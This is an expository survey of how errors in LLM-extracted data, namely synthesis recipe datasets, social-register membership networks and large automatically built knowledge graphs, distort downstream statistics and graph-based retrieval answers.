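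A recent language model also relies on temperature, though nobody trained it specifically on this dataset. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) tried 30 sets of heating conditions on each of eight oxides and measured the purity of the products. They then showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of recipes for the same oxide and asked which gave the purer product. It was right 72% of the time, and still 68% when they hid all the chemical names. Hiding the temperatures reduced its accuracy by about 14 percentage points. The chemical names mattered more for one oxide that forms only at low temperature, where hiding them reduced accuracy from 62% to about 25%. The test covered only eight materials, most of which respond strongly to heat, so it cannot show how the model would do on inorganic materials in general.

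### What people found in the unusual recipes

The dataset did lead to a discovery, which came from unconventional recipes. Sun reasoned that a recipe with common ingredients and round numbers had probably worked almost immediately, while an odd temperature such as 835 °C suggested long trial and error. He sorted the recipes into simple and complex ones. Most recipes for oxides of three metals start from three simple powders, but in some, chemists first combined two of the metals into an intermediate compound.

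Each recipe listed its source paper, so Sun could read the originals. One was about Sr₂FeMoO₆, an oxide of strontium, iron and molybdenum. When all the ingredients were heated together, strontium and molybdenum formed an unwanted compound. Combining strontium with iron first and then adding molybdenum gave a pure product.

Sun and his colleagues explained this with calculated reaction energies. Three grains of powder rarely meet at one point, so reactions probably start between two ingredients at a time. Forming the unwanted compound uses up 93% of the available energy, which leaves little to drive the last step, while forming the strontium-iron compound uses only 25%. This suggested a general strategy of starting with an intermediate that keeps most of the energy for the final reaction. Once they knew what to look for, they found about 20 such recipes in the dataset.

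They then tested the idea in the laboratory. X-ray and microscope observations of YBCO showed the ingredients reacting in pairs. A robotic laboratory made 35 known oxides both from the usual powders and from high-energy intermediates, and the intermediates often gave better results. Some of the best intermediates are not in the dataset, so a model trained on it would have been unlikely to propose them. The hypothesis is less reliable for sulfides, possibly because of their chemistry rather than the lack of sulfide recipes.

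The success depended on human review of a few extracted records. An unusual recipe can be a valuable exception or an extraction error, and Sun had to open the paper to tell which. A program that removed outliers to raise precision could have deleted the evidence for the discovery.

### What language models have changed

Sun and David expected language models to save much of the labour. About 40 members of the Berkeley group had spent several afternoons labelling sentences, and the lead authors then annotated hundreds of paragraphs each. In 2024, one round of training GPT-3.5 Turbo on all the solid-state paragraphs would have cost about $170. But Sun and David thought that experts would still have to check for details the models had invented, and that better extraction could not add variety missing from the literature.

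An early study, *ChatGPT Chemistry Assistant for Text Mining and Prediction of MOF Synthesis* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reported precision, recall and F1 of 90–99% for metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), a class of porous crystals. Results on broader collections are lower.

Ceder and others at Berkeley have since built a larger dataset with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It has 80,806 solid-state syntheses, and 18,869 of them list impurities, which the first dataset left out. In *Text-mined dataset of solid-state syntheses with impurity phases using Large Language Model*, Lee, Cruse and colleagues (2025) measured a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.97 for precursors, and 0.90 and 0.69 for targets. The test was easier than the real task because the researchers left out 19 of the 78 sampled papers as too hard to annotate. They excluded another five because the model's output was blank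 or malformed. Those five contained 15 reactions, and counting these as missed lowers recall for targets to about 0.58. To raise precision, the researchers also dropped papers with several synthesis protocols from the dataset, so it still has the same kind of selection as the first.

Information on impurities makes the recipes more useful. For the ceramic Ti₃AlC₂, starting from the pure elements gave a clean product in 52 of 91 reports, while starting from two ready-made compounds did so in 32 of 34. But the dataset treats a product as pure if its recipe lists no impurity, so when the model misses the only impurity in a paper, the dataset falsely records a clean product. Recall for impurities was 0.90, measured on only 21 examples.

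*LeMat-Synth* (Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues, 2025) covers more methods, and the current version of the study uses models from 2026. The researchers extracted 58,000 procedures from 81,000 open-access papers. Experts rated the best extractor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at an average of 3.67 out of 5. It was too expensive to run on the full collection, so the researchers used a cheaper model that had scored 3.25. The extracted procedures were often incomplete when a paper gave details for only one of several samples made the same way.

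They also used an LLM judge to select 30,000 procedures as a high-quality subset. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement with the experts, this judge scored 0.17 and the best judge scored 0.28, both with wide margins of error. Such a weak judge could skew the subset, just as the failed equations skewed the Berkeley recipes, and the "high-quality" label would make the skew harder to notice.

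Models that read figures can recover some data that older programs missed. Papers on superconductors often discuss only their best sample in the text, while a graph shows the whole series. Lederbauer and colleagues had a model read such graphs to find the temperature at which each sample becomes superconducting. In a test on 48 samples, its readings differed from the values in the text by 2.7 degrees on average. When they applied it more widely, 14 of 543 values were implausibly high, and 13 of these were misreadings. A misreading that gives a plausible temperature would be harder to notice.

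Some researchers still extract data by hand, as Chung, Walsh and Payne (2025) did for 4,103 oxides because they considered the quality of text-mined datasets a limitation. Others clean the text-mined data before use. In *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials*, Prein, Pan and colleagues (2025) started with 33,343 of the Berkeley recipes and removed ambiguous or inconsistent entries. This left 18,804 recipes, of which only 9,255 were unique.

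Extracted recipes can also help make new materials when experts stay involved. *Closed‐Loop Solid‐State Synthesis Planning for Materials Discovery With Large Language Models* describes a system that drew on recipes from 4,407 papers to suggest how to make previously unreported battery materials. The researchers succeeded in fewer attempts by combining its suggestions with specialists' feedback, so the result does not show what the extracted recipes could achieve alone.

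No extractor can recover a failed experiment that nobody published. Sun and David hope robotic laboratories will help, because they can record every attempt along with details that papers leave out. Van Tilborg and colleagues produced a small record of this kind. It has purity measurements for 233 of 240 attempts and an entry for each of the seven that produced nothing to measure.

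## Membership networks extracted from social registers

Sun and David could detect missing recipes only because other databases list the known compounds. Most people who use an extracted knowledge base have no such list, so they can't tell how much its errors distort the statistics they calculate from it. Cai and O'Connor (2025) measured this distortion in *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*. They took old books for which a correct graph exists, had language models extract the same graph from page scans, and ran common network analyses on both versions.

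Social registers are printed directories of a region's prominent families that list each person's clubs. Sociologists use them to study how elites mix. The graph extracted from them is about as simple as a knowledge graph can be, with two kinds of node (people and clubs) and one relation (membership).

### Fifteen registers and 420 extracted graphs

The study covers Denver in 1931, Rhodesia in 1963 and 13 southern US states in 1951.

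| Register | Pages | People | Clubs | Memberships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 34 | 358 | 248 | 1,352 |
| Southern states (13 registers) | 826 | 6,188 | 3,107 | 13,262 |
| Rhodesia | 169 | 898 | 767 | 2,367 |

In *Relation Extraction Across Entire Books to Reconstruct Community Networks*, Cai, McQuade and colleagues (2025) made the correct graphs partly by hand. Two of them annotated the whole Denver book. For the other books, they corrected the scanned text by hand, and one of them wrote extraction rules for each book, using up to 540 lines of code. Two others independently annotated four to six random pages per book, or about 200 facts, and the membership rules got every one right. A perfect score on 200 facts is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, so the "correct" graphs may contain a few mistakes.

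Cai and O'Connor used four text-recognition systems to turn the scans into text: Google's Document AI, Amazon's Textract, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet. Seven language models then read each version of the text: Gemini 1.5, Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3. For a given book, every model received the same instructions and one worked example. This produced 28 graphs per register, or 420 in all. Cai and O'Connor needed bad graphs as well as good ones to study how damage grows, so they did not aim for the best possible accuracy.

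The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy levels are out of date. The relation between error and damage may stay valid for longer, because it depends on the mistakes in a graph and the shape of the network, not on which model made the mistakes. It would change if newer models made a different mix of mistakes.

### Where the false links came from

Recall was generally higher than precision, so the models added more false memberships than they missed true ones. Cai and O'Connor sampled 280 false memberships from each of Denver, Rhodesia and Tennessee (the southern state with the median number of people) and sorted them by cause.

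| Cause | Denver | Tennessee | Rhodesia | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor misspelling within a word | 67% | 0% | 0% | extra node |
| At least one wrong word in a name | 6% | 26% | 23% | extra node |
| Two names treated as one | 19% | 0% | 18% | extra node |
| Wrong name from the text, already in the graph | 4% | 49% | 28% | link to the wrong node |
| Wrong name from the text, not in the graph | 4% | 21% | 29% | extra node |
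| Invented name | 0% | 4% | 2% | extra node |

The sample contains ten false links from each combination of text-recognition system and language model. A combination that made few errors therefore counts as much as one that made many, and the percentages describe an average combination rather than all errors pooled together.

A misspelling creates an extra node because the program identifies each node by its name. If one entry reads "Garden Club" and another "Gardon Club", the graph contains two clubs. Cai and O'Connor standardised punctuation and common abbreviations before building the graphs, but they describe no step for merging misspelled names. They therefore measured the effect of errors in a pipeline with very light entity resolution. In Denver, 96% of the sampled false links created an extra node, compared with 72% in Rhodesia and 51% in Tennessee.

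As a result, a graph can have roughly the right number of links but far too many nodes. When the smaller Llama 3 model processed Textract's version of the Denver register, its graph had 33% too many nodes but 1% too few links. On Textract's version of the Rhodesia register, the same model more than doubled the number of nodes. Claude Sonnet's node count stayed within 6% of the true number for all three registers, whichever system had produced the text.

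Tennessee had a different problem, since almost half of its false links connected a person and a club that were both already in the graph. The layout of the southern registers makes this mistake easy. A list of clubs with no title applies to the first two people in the entry, while a list that starts with "Mrs." applies only to the wife. A model that overlooks the title will also give the husband his wife's clubs, and a schema check would accept those links. This mistake may explain why GPT-4o found 12–15% too many memberships in Tennessee, while its count for Denver was almost exactly right.

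### One misspelling in a small network

The number of connected components is one of the most fragile network statistics. A connected component is a group of nodes that have links among themselves but none to the rest of the graph. Researchers interpret a large number of components as a sign of many isolated communities.

Suppose a town has 100 people, 20 clubs and 250 memberships, and chains of shared clubs connect everybody. Ada Finch belongs only to the Garden Club. The page is smudged, so the program records her as a member of the "Gardon Club".

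| Measure | Correct graph | With the misspelling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memberships | 250 | 250 | none |
| Average clubs per person | 2.5 | 2.5 | none |
| Average links per node (average degree) | 4.17 | 4.13 | −1% |
| Average members per club | 12.5 | 11.9 | −5% |
| Density (memberships as a share of all person–club pairs) | 12.5% | 11.9% | −5% |
| Share of nodes in the largest component | 100% | 98% | −2% |
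| Connected components | 1 | 2 | +100% |

The program got 249 of 250 memberships right, for an F1 of 0.996. Its one error placed Finch in a club that does not exist, and she and that club form a separate component, which doubles the number of components from one to two.

If Finch had also belonged to the Tennis Club, that link would have kept her in the main group, and the misspelling would only have added a club. People with a single membership are therefore the most likely to be cut off by such an error. The relative effect of an extra component is larger when there are few real ones. It adds 9% in Denver, which has 11, but only about 1% in Rhodesia, which has 74.

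### How the damage grew as accuracy fell

Cai and O'Connor grouped the extracted graphs into four bands by F1. For each measure, they calculated the relative bias, which is the extracted value minus the true value, divided by the true value. The table gives the averages for some of their measures. Communities are densely linked groups that an algorithm finds within the graph.

| Measure | F1 of 0.92 or more | 0.84–0.92 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.40–0.76 |
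|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected components | +47% | +72% | +179% | +270% |
| Communities | +13% | +26% | +72% | +134% |
| Density | −5% | −9% | −17% | −35% |
| Share of pairs of people with a club in common | −5% | −14% | −21% | −40% |
| Share of nodes in the largest component | −2% | −4% | −8% | −17% |
| Average shortest path in the largest component | +1% | +3% | +4% | +11% |
| Average clubs per person | −1% | −4% | −5% | −7% |

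In the top band, the average relative error, ignoring direction, was below 8% for 12 of the 17 measures. Cai and O'Connor name two exceptions, the numbers of components and communities, and describe their bias as "slightly higher". That is a mild description for components, whose number was overstated by 47%, enough to turn Denver's 11 into 16. The bias in the lowest band would turn them into 41. Three other measures exceeded 8%, one of them only just. The largest error among these three was 15%, for the sizes of all clubs, where a single wrong name makes a big difference to a club with two or three members.

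The errors were also consistently in the same direction. For components in the top band, the average error was 0.469 ignoring direction and 0.467 with direction included. If some graphs had shown too few components, their errors would have cancelled out some of the overcounts and made the second figure clearly lower. A historian therefore can't remove the bias by averaging over many registers.

Comparisons between places are at particular risk. Suppose two towns each have 30 components, but one register is clearly printed and the other is faded. If the extracted graphs have F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.80, the average biases would give about 44 components for the first town and 84 for the second. The historian might conclude that the second town's elite was far more divided, when only the legibility of the registers differed. The same error could affect a study of change over time if older books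 are harder to read.

These errors make a network look more loosely connected than it was, so a finding that an elite was tightly connected is safer than a finding that it was loosely connected.

Club sizes followed no such pattern. Among the ten largest clubs, some came out too large and others too small, though the average error rose from 4% in the top band to 28% in the lowest. F1 can also be a poor guide to this error, as Cai and colleagues found for Rhodesia. On text from Gemini, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.86 and an average error of 19% for the ten largest clubs, while the smaller Llama 3 model had an F1 of 0.69 and an error of 17%. One likely reason is that a false member and a missing member cancel out in a count. This can help only researchers who need a club's size rather than its members' names.

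### Why simulated errors failed

A correct graph takes so much work to make that researchers often study errors by damaging a known graph artificially. Cai and O'Connor tested whether this gives realistic results. Their simulations matched the precision and recall of the real extractions. Each one kept a share of the true links equal to the recall, then added false links according to this formula:

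false links added = (1 / precision − 1) × true links kept

With recall set to 0.9 and precision to 0.8, the simulation keeps 900 of a graph's 1,000 true links and adds 225 false ones (900 / 1,125 = 0.8).

They tried four ways of placing the false links. Two are common in network research and leave the set of nodes unchanged. One links people and clubs at random, and the other, preferential attachment, favours nodes that already have many links. The remaining two imitate the errors in the registers. One attaches new nodes to existing ones, as if the program had picked up a wrong name, and the other redirects true links to new "misspelled" nodes. The table shows the bias each method produced in the top and bottom bands.

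| Source of errors | Components, top band | Components, bottom band | Density, top band | Density, bottom band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real extraction | +47% | +270% | −5% | −35% |
| Random links | +18% | +4% | +2% | +25% |
| Preferential attachment | +69% | +419% | +1% | +18% |
| New nodes | +96% | +504% | −21% | −63% |
| Misspelled nodes | +204% | +1,539% | −21% | −66% |

The two common methods got the direction of the density bias wrong. When precision is lower than recall, these methods add more links than they remove without changing the number of possible person–club pairs, so density rises. Real extraction also adds people and clubs, which increases the number of possible pairs. In the Denver graph with 33% too many nodes, the number of links was almost right, but if the extra nodes were spread evenly over people and clubs, the number of possible pairs would be 76% too high and density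 would be 44% too low. Both methods got the direction of the bias right for components.

The two tailored methods got both directions right but exaggerated the size of the bias. In Cai and O'Connor's figures, the misspelling method overstated the bias in components by a factor of 4.4 to 5.7, and the new-node method by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. For density, both methods overstated it by a factor of about two to four. These figures contradict Cai and O'Connor's statement that the methods overstated the bias at least fourfold for every measure.

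They attribute the failure mainly to simulating one type of error at a time. In the tailored simulations, every false link involves a new node, whereas in Tennessee about half of the false links went to existing nodes. Two other reasons seem likely. A program may misspell a club the same way on several pages, which creates one extra node, while the simulation creates a new node each time. Removing links at random can also leave people with no links, which can't happen in an extracted graph because every node comes from a triple. The sizes of the small components fit this explanation. Their average size in the real graphs was within 7% of the truth, at about three nodes, while in the worst graphs with random links it was close to one.

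Cai and O'Connor recommend simulating several types of error together, based on manual inspection of real output. The proportions of each type would have to come from similar material, because those from Denver would be badly wrong for Tennessee. Without such a simulation, measuring how far errors distort a statistic still requires a correct graph for at least part of the collection.

### How far the 0.92 threshold applies

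Cai and O'Connor offer an F1 of about 0.92 as a guideline for choosing an extraction method. The number is the lower edge of their top band, not a calculated point where the damage suddenly increases. The average error in the share of people with a club in common rose fairly steadily across the four bands, from 5% to 16%, 25% and 43%. Different bands or a different tolerance for error would have produced a different threshold. An F1 of 0.92 is clearly too low for counting components.

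The evidence is also narrower than it looks, because 13 of the 15 registers are sections of one book. The bands may reflect differences between books as well as differences in accuracy. Across the eight combinations of text recognition and language model that Cai and colleagues report, the best F1 for Rhodesia was 0.86, while Denver and Tennessee each had some scores above 0.92. The top band therefore probably contains few or no graphs from Rhodesia, and that book may account for part of the greater damage in the lower bands. Differences between books can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the direction of the bias mostly held within each book when Cai and O'Connor plotted the graphs individually.

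Ordinary prose is a harder test than a directory, which lists names and clubs in a fairly regular order. The full collection includes registers from Miami, Boston and New York with up to 11 types of relation, such as colleges and yacht names, but Cai and colleagues left these for future work. Gajo, Rosati and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Underperform Graph-Based Parsers on Supervised Relation Extraction for Complex Graphs* that language models still perform worse than small specialised parsers when the relations in a text form a complex graph. Many collections may therefore never reach 0.92. A collection that reaches it could still contain errors that hardly arise with club memberships, such as reversing which company bought the other.

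The same errors also affect other kinds of network differently. In *Impact of Entity Disambiguation Errors on Social Network Properties*, Diesner, Evans and Kim studied emails from the energy company Enron. Treating every address as a separate person made the company look larger and less coherent than it was, much as misspellings did in the registers. The chairman, Kenneth Lay, alone had 26 addresses. In data on medical papers, the usual shortcut of identifying authors by surname and initials merged different people, which made the field look more closely connected than it was.

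False merges can enlarge a network's largest component with little effect on the number of links. In *Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015), methods based on initials changed the number of links by about 1% or less on average but enlarged the largest component by 24 to 37 percentage points.

Fegley and Torvik (2013), in *Has Large-Scale Named-Entity Network Analysis Been Resting on a Flawed Assumption?*, compared the effects of wrongly splitting and wrongly merging people in a network of 3.17 million biomedical authors. Splitting one author into several had little effect. Merging everyone with the same surname and initials reduced the number of authors to 2.18 million and raised the average number of co-authors from 16.8 to 24.9. It also reduced the clustering coefficient, the share of cases in which two co-authors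 of the same person have also written together, from 0.265 to 0.066. Unlike Ada Finch, who had only one link, authors have many, so the records for a split author often still share co-authors, which is probably why splitting did little harm.

Splitting one person's identity into several can distort how individuals rank in a network of collaborators. *ALFAA* (2019), a study of software developers, used a measure that rates people highly if their contacts are well connected too. The cut-off for the lowest-scoring quarter of developers rose from 0.007 to 0.024 after split identities were corrected.

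Merging similarly spelled names in the registers would probably remove many of Denver's extra nodes, but it could also merge a father with a son whose name differs by one initial. A correct number of components is weak evidence that the individual links are right, because false merges join components and misspellings split them, so a program that made both errors could get the total right by accident.

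Human reviewers could concentrate on the small components. In the correct Denver graph, only about 32 of the 606 nodes lie outside the largest component. Even with some false components added, one person could check these entries against the printed pages fairly quickly and correct the statistic that the errors distort most. This check would miss the errors typical of Tennessee, which are false links between real people and real clubs, because those links are usually in the largest component.

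## AutoSchemaKG and question answering over extracted graphs

The graphs from social registers had only one type of relation, and Cai and O'Connor could compare them with correct versions. Graphs that language models extract from general text have far more types, and people mostly use them to answer questions. Each answer needs only a few facts, so a wrong fact does no harm until an answer uses it.

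In *AutoSchemaKG*, Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe are the largest automatically built knowledge graphs. They call their method fully autonomous because people neither write the schema nor check the facts.

### Extraction first, schema afterwards

The text came from English Wikipedia, abstracts of scientific papers, and 3% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, processed the text in chunks of up to 1,024 tokens and extracted facts in three passes.

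The first pass looks for links between entities (named things). From the invented passage about Norvik Instruments, it might extract (Norvik Instruments, bought, Halden Optics). The second pass links entities to events, which are short statements such as "Norvik Instruments bought Halden Optics in 2007". Events can include a date or condition that a link between two names would leave out. The third pass links events to each other, for example to record that Lindqvist was chief executive before Moen.

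A language model then creates the schema. For every entity, event and relation, it writes at least three phrases that describe its type, some specific and some general. It might describe Norvik Instruments as an "instrument maker", a "company" and an "organisation". For entities, the prompt also includes some neighbouring nodes, which should help the model distinguish a company from a town of the same name. The phrases become concept nodes, and each entity or event links to its concepts.

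AutoSchemaKG creates its schema after extracting the facts, so the schema can describe them but not reject them. A hand-written schema could rule out a city as the founder of a company, but here the model would add whatever type seemed to fit. Bai and colleagues report a 95% match with human schemas in their abstract and 92% in their introduction. They tested what share of the types in three existing datasets the method could reproduce, counting phrases with a similar meaning as matches. An 8-billion-parameter model, the size they used for extraction, scored between 59% and 99% depending on the dataset and the measure. The test measures recall, so superfluous types would not lower the score.

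| Source | Text chunks | Entities and events | Links extracted from text | Links to concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.6 million | 236 million | 450 million | 1.04 billion |
| Paper abstracts | 7.9 million | 168 million | 328 million | 0.82 billion |
| Common Crawl | 35.0 million | 937 million | 1.77 billion | 4.18 billion |

The often-quoted total of over 900 million nodes and 5.9 billion links is for the Common Crawl graph alone. About 70% of those links connect something to a concept, so they record its type rather than what a web page said about it. Building all three graphs took 78,400 graphics-processor hours, or about nine years on a single processor.

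### What a 1% error rate means at this size

Bai and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to grade the results. It received each document with the extracted triples, identified the incorrect triples and listed the missing facts.

| Type of link | Wikipedia: precision | Wikipedia: recall | Common Crawl: precision | Common Crawl: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity to entity | 99.1% | 90.1% | 95.7% | 84.6% |
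| Event to entity | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.9% | 87.9% |
| Event to event | 99.6% | 93.6% | 99.9% | 93.2% |

These are very good scores for a small model, but they depend on one LLM judge, which can make mistakes. Recall also depends on which facts the judge lists. Events probably score so well because they stay close to the wording of the text, which leaves less room for misreading. The test compares each triple with the document it came from, so it cannot detect false merges, and it doesn't cover the links to concepts.

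If 1% of the links extracted from Common Crawl are wrong, the graph contains 17.7 million wrong links. The judge's figures imply about 19 million. Links between entities make up less than a quarter of the extracted links but would account for roughly 18 million of those errors, or 94%. A user who inspected 100 random links would find about one error and reasonably conclude that the graph was excellent.

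The Wikipedia graph has more missing facts than wrong ones. It contains about 114 million links between entities, of which 113 million should be correct. If these are 90.1% of the facts in the text, another 12 million are missing, or about 12 for every wrong link.

An omission does little harm if the user treats a missing fact as unknown, but more if the user treats it as a "no". Suppose a company checks 1,000 suppliers for ties to a sanctioned firm, using a graph that contains 90% of the true ties and no false ones.

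| Suppliers with a tie | Ties in the graph | "No" answers | Wrong "no" answers | Share of "no" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 500 | 450 | 550 | 50 | 9.1% |

In the first row, a "no" is almost always right, but the company is looking for the ten suppliers with a tie, and it has still missed one of them. Getting a complete list is even harder. If a firm has ten subsidiaries and each has a 10% chance of being missing, the graph will list all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10 = 0.35), assuming omissions are independent.

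The program is less likely to omit a fact that several documents repeat. If three documents state the same fact and the program has an independent 10% chance of missing it in each, the fact is absent from the graph only 0.1% of the time. Omissions therefore mostly affect facts that appear in a single document, and those are also the facts a user would find hardest to look up elsewhere.

Another test by Bai and colleagues suggests that conventional graphs, which link only entities, lose much more than a tenth of what a text says. They had a model write five multiple-choice questions about each of 200 Wikipedia passages. Llama-3-8B answered 46% correctly with no text and 99% with the original passage. It answered 65% correctly with only the links between entities, and 93% with the full set of triples, which also covers events. The entity links thus gave 35% of the improvement that the passage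 gave, and the full set gave 89%. This result is compatible with 90% recall for entity links if many of the questions were about facts other than relations between two named things.

### From a question to an answer

Most systems that answer questions from extracted graphs use a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program retrieves material related to the question and a language model writes an answer based on it. Plain RAG splits documents into passages, turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Graph-based RAG looks up nodes that match the question and follows their links, which can lead to a relevant passage that shares no words with the question.

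Suppose someone asks the Norvik archive, "Who runs the company that owns Halden Optics?" The program finds the node for Halden Optics. Many systems then use a method called Personalized PageRank, which gives the starting node a score of 1 and spreads it along the links in repeated rounds. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MemGraphRAG*, use this rule:

new scores = 0.5 × scores passed along the links + 0.5 × starting scores

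Suppose Halden Optics links only to Norvik Instruments, which also links to its three chief executives, Lindqvist, Moen and Berg. After one round, Halden Optics and Norvik each have a score of 0.5. In the second round, Norvik divides its score among its four neighbours, so each chief executive gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.0625. The program passes the highest-scoring facts, or the passages they came from, to the model. The answer depends on three facts, and if each is 95% reliable, all three are right about 86% of the time, as calculated earlier.

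If Norvik had 40 links instead of four, each neighbour would get 0.00625, a tenth as much. The chief executives would then compete with 36 other neighbours for a place in the model's input. Real systems also consider how closely each fact matches the question, but a cluttered graph still makes it harder to select the right facts.

Three kinds of error could affect answers from this archive as follows.

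| Error in the graph | Question | Correct answer | Likely answer with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost negation: (Anders, invested in, Norvik Instruments) | Did the founder's brother invest in the company? | No | Yes |
| Duplicate node: the trade fair is linked to "M. Lindqvist", not to "Maria Lindqvist" | Has the founder attended a trade fair? | Yes | There is no record of it |
| Irrelevant link: Halden Optics once exhibited at a fair run by Eva Dahl | Who runs the company that owns Halden Optics? | Tomas Berg | Eva Dahl, if her name crowds out Berg's |

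**Lost negation.** *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity". A program may drop the "not" and store a triple in which he won the prize for relativity. A large model might catch this mistake because Einstein's prize appears many times in its training data. It would have no basis for catching a similar mistake about Anders, who does not appear in that data.

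**Duplicate node.** *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) examines graphs built from an article on butterflies. Microsoft's GraphRAG produced separate nodes for "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies". A search can miss facts if these nodes stay separate, as with the two Lindqvist nodes, but merging them could make the graph say that butterflies in general lay eggs, when only females do.

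Gao and Metaxas therefore leave such nodes separate and let the search jump between similar ones, while a language model discards whatever does not help answer the question. On three sets of questions that require several facts, these jumps raised the share of exactly correct answers from 32% to 44%, from 57% to 63%, and from 53% to 58%. This suggests that graph-based systems miss many answers because of broken connections. The jumps could also cause errors, such as taking a search for the founder of Norvik to the cellist with the same name.

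Zhuang and colleagues describe how a graph search for a question about the impacts of climate change might return passages about economic policy because the two topics are weakly linked. Such a link may be true, in which case an accuracy test that compares triples with their sources would count it as correct even though it makes the answer worse.

### More evidence, and more clutter

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of clutter on a set of medical questions. They measured evidence recall, the share of the needed evidence that the search found, and relevance, how closely the retrieved text fits the question. Plain RAG had a recall of 71.8% and a relevance of 62.9%. GFM-RAG, a graph-based system, had a higher recall of 84.3% but a relevance of only 38.5%. It also gave fewer correct answers, 58.2% compared with 61.1% for plain RAG with five passages.

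Zhuang and colleagues found a similar drop in relevance, to between 36.9% and 54.6% for the graph-based systems they tested. This is weak confirmation because both studies used the same medical questions and share an author.

Graphs help more when an answer requires several documents. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, GFM-RAG correctly answered 61.1% of such questions in a set based on Wikipedia, while plain RAG answered 45.4%. Some newer graph-based systems also retrieve much less irrelevant text than the earlier ones. HippoRAG2 and LinearRAG had relevance scores of 88% and 86% on simple factual questions from the medical set, so using a graph does not have to result in the low relevance of the earlier systems.

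LinearRAG, by Zhuang and colleagues, records only which names occur in which sentences and passages, and uses these connections to find passages for the model to read. It writes no relation triples, so it cannot turn "did not win" into "won". In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, it had a higher average accuracy (57.2%) than the 11 other graph-based baselines, and only their own system, MemGraphRAG, did better (59.3%). Extracted relations may add little if the model can read the passages.

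The results in *AutoSchemaKG* are consistent with this. Bai and colleagues searched the same graphs with two methods. Think-on-Graph answers from chains of linked facts, while HippoRAG2 uses the graph to rank passages. On questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, Think-on-Graph gave the exact answer 40.0% of the time and HippoRAG2 65.3%. The methods also differ in other ways, so the gap may not be due only to the passages.

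Even with the better method, the graphs had no consistent advantage over a good text search. The 12–18% improvement that Bai and colleagues claim is over two older search methods. The best modern embedding model in their comparison scored 57.5% on the same questions, well below the graph's 65.3%. On the two other question sets, that model scored slightly higher than the graph, with 62.8% against 61.8% and 34.7% against 31.8%.

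### Removing 40% of a graph

If much of a graph is clutter, deleting part of it should do little harm. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing triples whose pattern of types and relation was rare, such as (person, born in, country) in a graph with few birthplaces. Filtering out "40% of low-frequency triples" raised accuracy from 64.85% to 65.28%. The quoted phrase could mean 40% of the whole graph or 40% of its rare triples.

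The gain is about four more correct answers per 1,000 questions, too few to prove an improvement. The experiment suggests that the deleted triples contributed almost nothing to this test. They could still matter for a question the test didn't include, as the unusual synthesis recipes did for Wenhao Sun. MemGraphRAG has a built-in filter of this kind and uses a fact only if its pattern occurs often enough.

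MemGraphRAG also compares new facts with stored ones. If two conflict, a model rereads the source passages and decides which to keep or how to reconcile them. On one question set, turning this step off lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.0%. But when Wu and colleagues gave their cleaner graph to four other retrieval systems, average accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. For those systems, graph quality seems to have mattered less than how they searched the graph.

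*Less is More* describes DEG-RAG, a method that removes 40% of the entities by merging those with similar meanings. A language model then rates how reliable each triple seems, and DEG-RAG deletes the lowest-rated ones. The model receives only the triple, without its source text. This step could remove an absurd triple, but (Anders, invested in, Norvik Instruments) looks plausible and would probably stay.

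The researchers tested four graph-based systems on four collections of documents. Another language model compared answers from the original graph with answers from the cleaned graph and chose the better one in each pair. The cleaned graph won between 50.0% and 58.4% of the overall comparisons. The percentages mostly differ by multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests about 250 comparisons for each result. With that many comparisons, chance alone could shift a result by about six points, and only three of the 16 results exceed 50% by more than that.

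On two of the collections, answers from the cleaned graph were about as good even after the program had merged away 70% of the entities. *Less is More* takes this as evidence that graph-based RAG can tolerate some false merges. But the judge rated comprehensiveness, diversity, how well an answer helped the reader understand the topic, and overall quality, without comparing the answers with a list of correct ones. A false merge can even make an answer look better on these criteria. An answer about the founder of Norvik that also covered her recordings of the Bach suites would be more diverse, and a judge who didn't know there were two women might prefer it.

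### Errors that only misdirect a search

*A Tale of Two Graphs* gives the most reassuring count of how many extraction errors affect later steps. Its system, DualGraph, writes long research reports from web pages. The 6,014 triples mentioned earlier came from its first round of work on 100 research tasks. About 144 of them were anomalous, and only seven of those influenced a search before the system corrected them.

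DualGraph starts each task with an empty graph and fills it from the pages it finds. It then looks for relations with little evidence and for pairs of nodes with no link, and turns them into new searches. New evidence can correct an old triple. In one task, the system first recorded that misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in the media worsens legal barriers for transgender people. After finding more evidence, it reversed the relation and recorded the misrepresentation as a result of the legal barriers.

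DualGraph writes the report from extracts and summaries of the web pages, not from the triples, so a wrong triple can waste or misdirect a search but does not directly supply a sentence. It also treats a missing link as something to investigate instead of assuming that no relationship exists. With GPT-5, using the graph raised the average report score from 51.2 to 53.1 out of 100, so the graph was useful despite its errors.

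The low rate of use therefore does not apply to a program that answers directly from stored triples. If a user asks whether Anders invested in Norvik, the program may fetch that one triple and answer without a further search that could contradict it. Correcting an error also requires new evidence, and a company archive may contain only one document on the subject.

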